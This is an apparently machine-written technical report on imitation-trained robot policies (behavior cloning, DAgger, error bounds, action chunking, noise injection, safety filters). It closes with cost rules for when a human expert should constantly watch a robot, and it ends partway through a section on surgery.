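# Safety of Imitation-Trained Robots When an Expert Cannot Check Every Step

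## What an imitation-trained robot policy is and what the expert does

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. An expert performs a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's commands, and a learning algorithm then fits a program that reproduces those commands. This program, called a policy, turns what the robot senses at each moment into its next action. The expert, also called an "oracle" or "supervisor", is the person or program whose actions count as correct. In most robotics work, the expert is a human operator who drives the robot by remote control (teleoperation). People usually choose imitation learning because demonstrating a behavior is often easier or safer than programming it by hand, expressing it as a cost function, or letting the robot find it by trial and error (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles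 of Robot Autonomy*).

### Behavior cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. One example task, simulated in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), requires a robot arm to pick up a randomly placed ring and thread it onto a fixed peg. The state, meaning everything the policy receives as input, consists of the arm's joint angles and the ring's position and orientation. An action is a small movement and rotation of the gripper, plus a command to open or close it. A human recorded 30 demonstrations, which yielded 2,687 pairs of a state and the action the human chose in it, or about 90 per demonstration.

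Behavior cloning treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. The engineer picks a form for the policy π, typically a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and a loss that measures the gap between the policy's action and the expert's. If the loss is the squared error, training searches for the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where N is the number of recorded pairs, sᵢ is a recorded state and aᵢ is the expert's action in it. The expert's work is over once the recording stops.

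The formula has no term for whether the ring ends up on the peg. It also weights errors of the same size equally, although a one-centimetre error hardly matters while the gripper crosses open space and can ruin the attempt at the tip of the peg. The cloned policy threaded the ring in 24 of 100 attempts, even though Hoque and colleagues gave it extra expert data to match what the competing methods received.

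### What current policies look like

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it further on robot data, so that it maps camera images and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen" to motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, including 860 million in a smaller network that produces the movements. Engineers call this network the "action expert", but it has nothing to do with the expert who demonstrates. The network outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot often carries out only the first part before the model computes the next chunk.

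The smaller network produces its chunks by flow matching, which is closely related to the diffusion technique used in image generators. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes generation as starting from random noise and transforming it, over several iterations, into a chunk that fits the current observation. The extra computation is worthwhile because good demonstrations differ. Suppose half the operators carry the ring past an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy trained to minimize squared error would learn the average of the two routes, which runs into the obstacle. A flow or diffusion policy can represent both routes and follow one of them.

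Training is still largely imitation, since π0.7 is trained to make the recorded actions probable given the observations and the prompt. The recordings have become more varied. Ai and colleagues added failed episodes and autonomous runs by earlier models, with labels for quality and mistakes, so that a user can later prompt the model for fast, mistake-free work. Other developers start from a different kind of model. Runway's *Praxis-1* is a "world action model", which builds robot control on a model pretrained on video.

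Larger models and more data have not made these policies reliable. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 100 household tasks in simulation and supplied 20,000 teleoperated demonstrations, totaling about 1,950 hours. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, trained a single VLA on roughly one pass over that data and finished ninth. Their public submission fully completed 27.3% of the tasks, even with help from a controller that does not use imitation. On 14 tasks, they let a coding agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra drive the robot through software tools. The agent averaged 0.639 on those tasks, where 1 means that every goal condition holds at the end, while the learned policy averaged 0.108. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the team picked those tasks after seeing it do better on them.

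### Distribution shift

Suppose the gripper closes on the ring a few millimetres from where the human always grasped it, so the ring hangs at a slight tilt. No demonstration contains a tilted ring, so the training data doesn't determine what the policy outputs, and its next action is probably a little worse than the last. The ring reaches the peg at the wrong angle and wedges against its side. The demonstrations don't show how to free the ring, because the human never wedged it.

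The difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets is called distribution shift. (Gammelli and colleagues use the narrower statistical term "covariate shift".) Unlike a wrong answer in ordinary supervised learning, a robot's wrong action changes its next input, so errors compound. In the worst case, they grow with the square of the task's length.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game using laps driven by a human. More laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against one and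 had no example of how to get loose.

Shift can also come from outside, when somebody changes the lighting or puts new objects on the table. Broader training data helps with this. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), researchers at Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia tested how well a VLA handled the move from clean to randomized scenes. It succeeded in 10.7% of attempts after fine-tuning on robot data alone. When the researchers mixed in data that preserved its general understanding of images and text, it succeeded in 69.4%, though about three in ten attempts still failed.

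### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues' remedy was to collect the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches. They called the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot attempts the task again. At each time step a random draw settles who controls it: with probability β the expert's action goes to the motors, and with probability 1 − β the policy's action does.
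3. The expert labels every state in the attempt with the correct action, including the states where the policy was in control.
4. The engineer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. The next round begins, usually with a smaller β. At the end the engineer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

The controller in round i is πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, where π* is the expert, π̂ᵢ is the current learned policy, and βᵢ is the probability that the expert controls a given step. In the first round β = 1, so the expert controls every step. If β then halves each round, it is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the next three. Hoque and colleagues limited each attempt at the ring task to 175 steps. In a fourth round of that length, the expert would control about 22 steps but still label all 175, because β affects how often the learner is in control but not how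 many steps the expert labels.

The method worked well in the games. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The simplest schedule, which drops β to zero after the first round, often performed best, but halving β each round did slightly better in Super Mario Bros. When β dropped straight to zero, Mario spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, which produced repetitive data. With the slower schedule, an occasional expert action got him moving again.

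DAgger is hard to carry over to a physical robot partly because it needs so many labels. A lap of the kart track produced about 1,000 states, so 20 rounds required about 20,000 labels. The Mario experiments used 5,000 data points per round, with a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state as the expert. A person labeling a robot arm's motions one time step at a time cannot keep going for as long as such a program can.

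The other problem is that DAgger lets a barely trained policy act. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out that the random draw ignores the action the policy is about to take, so the robot carries out even a highly unsafe action with probability 1 − β. They also argue that unfamiliar states are more dangerous than average, because experts stay away from failure and so rarely demonstrate states near it. If they are right, the states where DAgger's labels are most informative are also the ones where a robot arm is most likely to break something. This problem didn't show up in the racing game, because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track without penalty.

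### Two reasons to call on the expert

An expert query is any request for the expert's input, whether a label for one state or a takeover, in which the expert controls the robot for a while in place of the policy. Queries are meant to teach the policy during training and to prevent harm while the robot is running. A query made to prevent harm can succeed even if the policy learns nothing from it.

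Hoque and colleagues measured the two effects, teaching and protection, separately on the ring task. They trained policies with several variants of DAgger, then tested each policy alone and again with an expert available to take over. With HG-DAgger, in which a human watches and decides when to step in, the policy succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts alone and in 20 of 20 with takeovers. SafeDAgger hands over control when it predicts a large discrepancy, the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. Its policy succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts alone, no better than behavior cloning, but in 17 of 20 with takeovers. LazyDAgger, a modification that encourages longer takeovers, produced a policy that succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts alone and in 11 of 20 with takeovers. Samples of 20 are small, but SafeDAgger's policy did worse than LazyDAgger's alone and better with takeovers. A success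 rate achieved with an expert available therefore does not measure how well the policy performs alone, and a policy that performs well alone may still not get help at the right moments.

### Three forms of access

Experts can give their input in three ways, and each fits the two purposes differently.

An expert can label the robot's actions after it finishes an attempt, by going through the recording and marking the correct action in each state. This lets DAgger use a human expert without anyone standing by during the attempt. The labels can train the policy, but they come too late to prevent mistakes in that attempt. They may also be poor. Hoque and colleagues note that people struggle to identify the correct behavior in states they would never have entered themselves, unless they can interact with the environment directly. For example, an operator looking at a wedged ring on a screen cannot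 feel which way it will come loose.

In a *takeover*, the expert drives the robot out of trouble, which protects the current run and records a recovery that later training can use. Current VLA projects rely heavily on corrections of this general kind. In *PACER* (2026), a project on taking computers apart, engineers first fine-tuned a VLA on 710 teleoperated trajectories, then recorded 350 autonomous runs and used human corrections to improve the policy. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a VLA for tabletop work, uses a DAgger variant to learn from both the human's correction and the stretch of policy behavior it replaced. A takeover prevents harm only if somebody or something notices the trouble and somebody can reach the controls in time.

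With *continuous watching*, the expert observes the whole run and steps in at will, as in HG-DAgger, so the robot doesn't need a rule for requesting help, such as a confidence threshold. In HG-DAgger's training runs on the ring task, the human supplied about 20 actions per successful episode and the policy about 97, so the expert steered for roughly one step in six but had to watch all of them. Reducing this effort also carries risks. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in the survey *Physical AI* that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

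### Risk-sensitive tasks and CVaR

How much expert time a task should get depends on how much harm its failures can do. A robot arm that drops a foam ring loses a few seconds. The same arm moving a fork toward a person's mouth may succeed a thousand times and cause an injury the next time. A task is risk-sensitive when rare failures account for most of the harm. Risk sensitivity depends on the task and its surroundings, so the same policy can be good enough for foam rings and unacceptable for glass ones.

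Averaging over all runs hides this property. A common measure that shows it is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the cost of only the worst runs. For example, CVaR at 5% is the average cost of the 5% of runs with the highest cost.

In an invented example, two policies each try to thread the ring 100 times. Policy A drops the ring in 20 runs, and each drop costs $5 in lost time. Policy B fails once, driving the gripper into the peg and causing $100 of damage. Each policy's failures cost $100 in total, or an average of $1 per run.

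| Share of runs counted, worst first | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plain average) | $1 | $1 |
| 20% | $5 | $5 |
| 5% | $5 | $20 |
| 1% | $5 | $100 |

Policy B has the higher success rate, 99% against 80%, but the two policies have the same average cost. CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is four times as high for policy B as for policy A, and over the worst 1% it is twenty times as high. Over the worst 20%, the two are equal. Whoever chooses this share therefore decides how rare an accident can be and still count.

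"Risk" has another meaning in some of this literature. Hoque and colleagues use it for the estimated chance that the policy will fail the task from its current state, which this report calls predicted risk. A dropped ring and a wrecked gripper count equally as failures under this definition. A robot that called for help based only on predicted risk would tend to call far more often under policy A than under policy B, even though only policy B can do $100 of damage in a single run.

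## How small copying errors turn into failures, and what limits them without an expert

Several theorems bound how much compounding errors can degrade a robot's performance. These bounds range from not growing with the length of the task to growing exponentially with it. The theorems differ in what they assume about the expert, the robot and the form of the actions.

### The quadratic bound for behavior cloning

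Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the first one comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is at most ε. In the worst case the robot never gets back on course and pays 1 for that step and every later one, or T − t + 1 in total. Adding up over all t gives

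expected extra cost ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT².

The cost also cannot exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as min{T, εT²}, up to a constant factor. The independence assumption only simplifies the derivation. Ross and colleagues state the εT² bound without it and point to problems where the cost grows quadratically.

### The linear bound when mistakes are recoverable

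The quadratic bound assumes that one mistake ruins the rest of the run, but an expert could often repair the damage. The recovery cost μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If each lost step adds 1 to the total cost and an expert can straighten a tilted ring in five steps, that mistake adds 5.

To see how μ enters the bound, imagine a run in which the policy acts for the first k steps and the expert for the rest. Raising k from 0 to T turns a run by the expert alone into a run by the policy alone, changing who acts at one step each time. Each change worsens expected performance by at most μ if the two disagree at that step, and has no effect if they agree. If they disagree with probability ε, the T changes together worsen expected performance by at most μεT.

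In this argument, ε is the error rate in the states that the *policy* reaches. Behavior cloning never measures this rate, but DAgger collects its labels in those states. Each round trains on all the data so far, so on average the policies do nearly as well as the best single policy could have done on all the data collected. At least one of them must therefore have a low error rate in the states it reaches.

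The table shows an invented case with one mistake per thousand steps (ε = 0.001) and μ = 5. The shortest task has 175 steps, which is the limit for one attempt in the simulated ring task.

| Task length T | Runs with a mistake | Expected lost steps without recovery | Quadratic bound εT² | Linear bound μεT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 16% | 14.5 | 30.6 | 0.9 |
| 350 | 30% | 54.9 | 122.5 | 1.8 |
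| 700 | 50% | 196.9 | 490 | 3.5 |

Going from 175 to 350 steps doubles the linear bound but multiplies the expected loss without recovery by 3.8. Using the same ε throughout slightly favors DAgger, because its policy must also copy the expert in awkward states that the expert would never enter, where copying is probably harder. At 175 steps, however, even if DAgger's error rate were 16 times as high, the linear bound would still be below 14.5 lost steps.

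The guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to μT, which would be 875 in the smallest case here, whereas Ross and colleagues' racing and Mario experiments needed about 20. Their proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural network training does not generally satisfy. Most importantly for safety, μ is a maximum, so if the policy can reach even one state where a wrong action knocks the ring off the table for good, μ can be as large as T and the linear bound becomes quadratic again. In the worst case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, DAgger cannot improve on behavior cloning.

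### When a longer task need not be harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that these two bounds make a weaker theoretical case for querying an expert during training than many researchers had long assumed. The paper studied behavior cloning with the log loss, which equals log(1/p) when the policy gives probability p to the expert's action. Many developers already use this loss, and it is standard for language models.

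With n demonstrations, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

except with probability δ. Here R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among. The number of steps T doesn't appear. For example, take a task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05. The bound is then about 0.14, so the policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 175 steps or 1,750.

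The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The policy and the expert act identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement in the policy's own run equals the chance that an expert run passes through a state where the policy would have acted differently. The demonstrations provide evidence about this chance. A run loses at most R if it contains a disagreement and nothing otherwise.

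This doesn't refute the quadratic bound, which remains true for a fixed ε. In the table, longer tasks had more runs with a mistake because ε stayed at 0.001. Foster and colleagues show that the share of runs with a mistake need not rise when the demonstrations get longer too, since each one then contains more labels. The result rests on four assumptions:

- The candidate policies include the expert's own policy.
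- The policy uses the same parameters at every time step, so a longer task does not enlarge the set of candidates.
- R stays fixed as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly.
- The expert always chooses the same action in the same state. With an expert who varies, the error shrinks only with the square root of n, and the necessary number of demonstrations can grow with T².

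Human operators violate the last assumption when they pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. They probably also violate the first, since they may use touch or memory of earlier steps, which the policy lacks.

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to interactive methods. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, so every mistake is easy to repair. On this problem, any algorithm, with or without access to an expert, loses at least a constant times T/n. So for some sets of candidate policies, interaction can't improve on log-loss cloning, even when mistakes are recoverable. However, n counts whole episodes, and an interactive learner gets a label at every step of each one. Querying the expert can still have an advantage when the data is measured in individual labeled states instead.

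The same paper gives cases where interaction does help. If even the best candidate picks wrong actions at some fixed rate, the loss from ordinary cloning can again grow with both R and T. In another example, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but any error in it is easy to correct at the second step. A cloning method needs many demonstrations to learn the first action, while DAgger can skip that action and learn the correction from a few episodes.

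In experiments, the loss didn't grow with the length of the task for a simulated two-legged walker or the Atari game Beamrider, and it grew only mildly in a simple driving game. When the task was to close open brackets in the right order, longer sequences made the imitator worse, apparently because the expert itself had to be more complex. The team gave each imitator the same network architecture as its expert, so the first assumption held by design, but it may not hold when the expert is a human.

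### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Most robots output numbers, such as joint angles or gripper speeds, rather than choosing from a list of actions, and small differences in those numbers matter to varying degrees. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that cloning can be far worse in this setting, even for a system that looks harmless.

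These systems are exponentially stable, both on their own and under the expert's control, so after a brief transient the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. For some of these systems, every learning method that returns a similarly simple policy, meaning one whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state, can still end up with an execution error on the order of 1.05^T times its error on the expert's own states, where T is the number of steps. At 175 steps, that factor is about 5,100. The growth stops at a cap that depends on how sharply the policy is allowed to change.

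The proof uses pairs of systems with identical demonstrations. In one such pair, the expert's runs vary along only one direction, and the expert acts the same way there in both systems. Let *a* be the strength of the policy's response to an error in the other direction. Each step multiplies the error by |1.4 + a| in the first system and by |a − 0.9| in the second. The first expert uses a = −1.4 and the second uses a = 0.9, so each would remove the error in one step. The learner never sees either response, because neither expert makes the error. A smooth policy has to use one value of *a*, and the best compromise, −0.25, still multiplies the error by 1.15 per step in both systems. After 50 steps, the error has grown more than a thousandfold.

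Both systems would settle down if the policy did nothing. Problems arise because the policy copies the expert's actions in the direction the demonstrations cover. In the first system, those actions cancel an interaction between the two directions that would otherwise damp the error.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but its error rose when it controlled the simulated system. Random commands produced less error over time than any of the learned policies. An engineer who judged such a policy by its accuracy on held-out demonstrations would have wrongly concluded that it was improving.

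The result for unstable systems is stronger. The expert keeps such a system steady, but without the right control it can go out of control, as a balancing robot does when it falls. For some of these systems, *every* method that learns only from the expert's undisturbed runs can have an error that grows like 2^T over T steps, up to a fixed ceiling. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 in 20 steps. This holds even if the learned policy is random, uses memory or changes abruptly. The theorem requires the state to have enough dimensions, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

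These are worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations spread smoothly over all directions around the expert's path and the expert steadies the system.

### Why these results are compatible

The two papers define a mistake differently. Foster and colleagues' proof needs runs in which the policy and the expert choose exactly the same actions. That is realistic when the actions are button presses or words. With continuous actions, an expert might turn a joint by 0.3000 radians where the policy turns it by 0.3001. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner gets arbitrarily close to the expert's action but almost never matches it exactly. The probability of a disagreement is then 1, so Foster and colleagues' type of guarantee shows only that the loss is at most R, which was already known.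 The classical εT² bound has the same problem, because ε is also 1.

A useful bound must therefore cover actions that are only *nearly* correct. How much their small errors affect performance depends on whether the robot and its surroundings shrink small differences or magnify them. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyzes this as a way to connect the discrete and continuous settings. However, rounding also introduces an error at each step, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can grow exponentially.

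Continuous actions don't always make errors compound. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the loss of a two-legged walker with continuous actions did not grow with the number of steps. The exponential theorem proves that hard systems exist, but it doesn't show how common they are among robots. It covers only methods that learn from the expert's undisturbed runs without further interaction and, for stable systems, only simple policies. This leaves room for remedies. Engineers can change the form of the policy, the demonstrations or the training objective without keeping an expert on call.

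### Executing actions in chunks

According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the usual argument for executing action chunks is that a policy that commits to several actions per observation makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. With chunks of 25 actions, a policy makes seven decisions in a 175-step task.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, offer a different explanation. In the exponential examples, the policy's reaction to a small error makes the error larger. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react, so a stable system has time to damp the error. They proved that with long enough chunks, the squared error of the whole run stays within a constant factor of the squared error on the expert's data, however long the task. The chunk length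 needed grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's steepness.

The proof requires open-loop stability, meaning that disturbances die out while the commands follow a fixed sequence. Many robot arms approximate this because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm toward them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyzes how that controller's gains, which determine how hard it corrects a position error, affect the growth of cloning errors.

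In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing somewhat longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate. Predicting long chunks but executing one action at a time helped much less. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without open-loop stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

More recent work questions whether stability is the main reason that chunking helps in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. They ran the policies in two ways: one executed chunks as usual, and the other made a new prediction at every step from an observation several steps old. The delayed policies succeeded at least as often as the chunked ones. The human's action was easiest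 to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps before, which suggests that people react with a lag. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding errors, but find that a delay often does so equally well. They attribute part of the remaining benefit to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from observations at many different delays.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability assumption by adding a small error to an action and tracking whether the error grew or shrank. Neither finishing the chunk blindly nor letting the policy replan consistently shrank the error. When an error grew during blind execution, replanning rarely made it clearly shrink. Open-loop stability should therefore be measured for the particular robot and task. Goyal also found that a trained predictor could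 use camera images and joint readings to predict whether errors would grow from a given state during blind execution, so this measurement may not always require a simulator.

Chunking also creates a direct safety risk, because the policy can't respond to anything that happens during a chunk. If a person reaches for the ring just after the camera takes the image used to plan the chunk, the arm completes its planned motion unless some other mechanism stops it.

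### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For unstable systems, no change to the learning method is enough in the worst case, so the data must change. In DAgger, the expert labels the learner's mistakes. DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration, and the expert's next commands show how to recover. DART adjusts the noise to resemble the learned policy's errors, which takes several rounds of training and data collection.

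Zhang and colleagues showed that a simpler version, with one round and no learned policy involved, can be enough:

1. The expert performs some of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the other demonstrations, the computer adds a small random amount to each command before it reaches the motors.
3. The computer records the command that the expert gave, without the added noise.
4. The engineer trains a policy on both sets with ordinary behavior cloning.

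Suppose an operator is moving the ring straight down toward the peg and the noise shifts it two millimetres to the left. The operator's next command moves it down and slightly to the right, so the recording contains a correction that a demonstration without noise would have lacked.

Steps 1 and 3 both matter. If the computer recorded the noisy commands, the policy would learn from the disturbance as well as the correction. In HalfCheetah with strong noise, recording the noisy commands was catastrophic, while recording the clean ones improved performance. The undisturbed demonstrations are necessary because noise shifts the robot's average path. A policy trained without them can keep an error that depends on the noise level, however well it fits the data.

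Zhang and colleagues proved that with an even mix of both kinds, the squared error of a run grows at most linearly with T. The noise doesn't need to cover every direction equally, because it pushes the robot farthest in the directions where disturbances grow fastest. The recordings therefore contain the most corrections where the policy most needs them. The 2^T result assumes that nobody disturbs the expert, so the two results are consistent.

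The method performed about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah, although it never collected data from the learned policy's own runs. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either, partly because a poor early policy can lead DAgger to collect poor data. In all of these tests, the expert was a trained program in simulation, which, unlike a person, doesn't tire or become confused when its commands produce unexpected motion.

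The theorem also assumes that the expert can steady the system and that both the expert's actions and the robot's response vary smoothly. Contact can violate the smoothness assumption, since a ring that just touches the peg may slide over it or jam. Zhang and colleagues caution that evenly distributed noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and they leave open how much benefit additional rounds with an expert would bring. In tasks like feeding a person, the noise would always have to be small enough to be harmless, and it may then be too small to produce useful corrections.

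### Building safety into training

All the methods so far are designed to copy the expert more faithfully. A policy can also learn from a training objective that treats some errors as worse than others. Researchers first tried this with risk-averse objectives. In 2017, Santara and colleagues proposed RAIL, which added CVaR to generative adversarial imitation learning. In that method, the policy practices in the environment until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. They aimed to improve the worst runs as well as the average.

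The idea did not become standard in robot training. It needs many practice runs, since even 100 runs include only one from the worst 1%. On a physical robot, each of those bad runs could also cause damage. Developers of large policies such as π0.7 instead try to discourage bad behavior by choosing and labeling the data.

A newer approach specifies which actions are safe and trains the policy toward them. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, tested it on a simulated race car. They used a safety filter, a program that replaces an unsafe action with the closest action it can certify as safe. Their filter checks 57 actions near the proposed one. For each, it predicts the car's path if the car took that action and then braked while steering to the center of the track. It accepts the action if the predicted path stays on the track for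 the next 15 steps, with a margin of two centimetres.

Engineers usually run such a filter while the robot operates, but Cao and Borrelli used one only in training, so the finished policy drives without it. After each ordinary imitation step, the training program takes up to eight safety steps, each moving the policy's actions toward the filter's current corrections.

Each trained policy drove the car from 120 starting positions for up to 12 laps. A run counted as a violation if the car went too far from the center line or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

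| Controller | Runs with a violation | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert program with filter while driving | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Cloning of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Safety penalty added to the imitation loss, best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

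Alternating the two kinds of steps cut violations from 15.3% to 1.0%, with almost the same lap time as plain cloning. Copying an expert whose actions had all passed the filter was less effective, because small errors in copying safe actions can still take the policy off the track. Adding a penalty to the imitation loss also helped, but the result depended heavily on the penalty's weight. At 100 times the best weight, 20.7% of runs had a violation and the laps were slower.

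The study still relied on an expert during training. Even the policy called "plain cloning" learned through DAgger, with a planning program that labeled up to 40,000 stored samples. No human had to label them, but a task without such a program would need another source of labels. The method also requires a model of the robot good enough to predict whether an action is safe. Such a model is much easier to get for a car on a known track than for a gripper among unfamiliar objects.

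The improvement also came about differently than the paper's theory describes. The theory assumes that a safety step changes the policy mainly in states that need a correction. In racing, the filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps, and most of the resulting change in the policy's actions was in states that needed no correction. Cao and Borrelli therefore used plain cloning to train new policies on the data DAgger had collected in each of two training runs. Policies trained on data from the training run with safety steps had violations in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 of 360 for those trained on data from the one without. The safety steps had apparently changed where the car drove during training, and so which states the expert labeled. A team with only a fixed set of recordings could not count on the same benefit. The paper's guarantees cover only the states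 in the training data, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter at run time as a fallback.

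## When an expert should watch all the time, and when one expert can serve many robots

Better training makes failures rarer but seldom eliminates them, so whoever runs a robot has to decide how closely a person should supervise it. An expert can watch all of every run, or one operator can oversee many robots and turn to one only when it needs help.

### A cost rule for constant watching

Constant watching pays for itself when

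p · H · s > w

Here p is the probability that a run fails, H is the average harm per failure, s is the share of failures the watcher can stop, and w is the cost of having someone watch one run. The left side is the average harm the watcher prevents per run.

The table applies the rule to two robots, using invented figures. The surgical robot performs a one-hour step of an operation while a surgeon watches at $400 an hour. The delivery robot makes a half-hour trip while an operator watches at $20 an hour.

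| Illustrative case | p | H | s | Harm prevented per run | Cost of watching per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | 0.5% | $500,000 | 60% | $1,500 | $400 |
| Surgical robot, most errors too fast to stop | 0.5% | $500,000 | 10% | $250 | $400 |
| Delivery robot | 5% | $40 | 50% | $1 | $10 |
| Delivery robot, 1 failure in 100 injures a passer-by at a cost of $100,000 | 5% | $1,040 | 50% | $26 | $10 |

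In the first row, the surgeon would be worth the fee even if they stopped only 16% of failures. The delivery robot in the third row fails ten times as often, but watching it costs $10 per trip and would prevent only $2 of harm even if the watcher stopped every failure.

The rule uses average harm, but an operator who cares more about the worst runs can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm across a chosen fraction of the worst runs. The law may also require supervision regardless of the result.

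Most of the detailed cost figures for delivery robots come from simulation. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) priced 100 simulated food deliveries for each of seven navigation programs. The most successful program, CANVAS, had learned by imitation from about 41 hours of teleoperated driving. It delivered 70% of orders on time and intact and spoiled another 10%. The other 20% ended in a collision that would have required a person to go and recover the robot. On average, each run caused $3.89 in refunds, $6.58 in repairs, $6.00 in property damage and $14.38 in injuries to pedestrians, or about $31 in total.

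These runs lasted 1.7 minutes on average, so an operator at $20 an hour could have watched one for about 57 cents. Preventing just 2% of the harm would have covered that cost. The type of robot alone therefore doesn't determine whether it needs constant watching. A delivery robot with a policy this poor does, and will until its failure rate is much lower.

The injury figure is rough because Kim and colleagues scaled the cost of injuries in car crashes down to the robot's weight. When they ran the same policy on a physical robot, the robot injured nobody in eight deliveries, although someone had to recover it at the end of two.

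### Reaction time, irreversible harm and third parties

A watcher needs time to notice a failure, judge whether the policy will correct itself, and take control. CANVAS drove at an average of 1.1 metres per second in simulation, so the robot would travel 2.2 metres during a two-second reaction. A watcher could keep the robot from slowly drifting off a curb, but could not take over in time if a child stepped out one metre ahead.

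The table's second row shows the same problem in surgery. Watching no longer saves more than it costs there, because the surgeon can stop only one failure in ten. The robot still isn't safe to leave alone, since each unsupervised run would cause an average of $2,500 of harm. It needs a safeguard that works faster than a person, such as an automatic stop, or it has to move slowly enough for a person to keep up. If neither is possible, nobody should use it for that task.

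Irreversible harm strengthens the case for watching. The rule compares a constant watcher with no help, but the usual alternative is help that arrives late, so H should include only the harm that late help can't undo. If a delivery robot gets stuck against a curb, an operator who responds five minutes later can usually save the delivery, so constant watching prevents only a short delay. If a surgical robot cuts an artery, damage accumulates while the patient waits for help, and some of it may be permanent.

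The company that pays the watcher may not bear the harm to third parties. In the CANVAS runs, refunds and repairs came to about $10 per run, a third of the total harm, and pedestrians and property owners suffered the rest. A company that ignored their share could rationally decide against a watcher even if hiring one would be better overall. Passers-by also haven't agreed to the risk, unlike a patient who consents to an operation.

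### Surgery as the case for constant watching

In surgery, harm is severe and often irreversible, and watching the robot adds relatively little burden. A surgeon usually has to be present anyway for the rest of the operation, so w is only the value of what they could otherwise have done during the robot's step.

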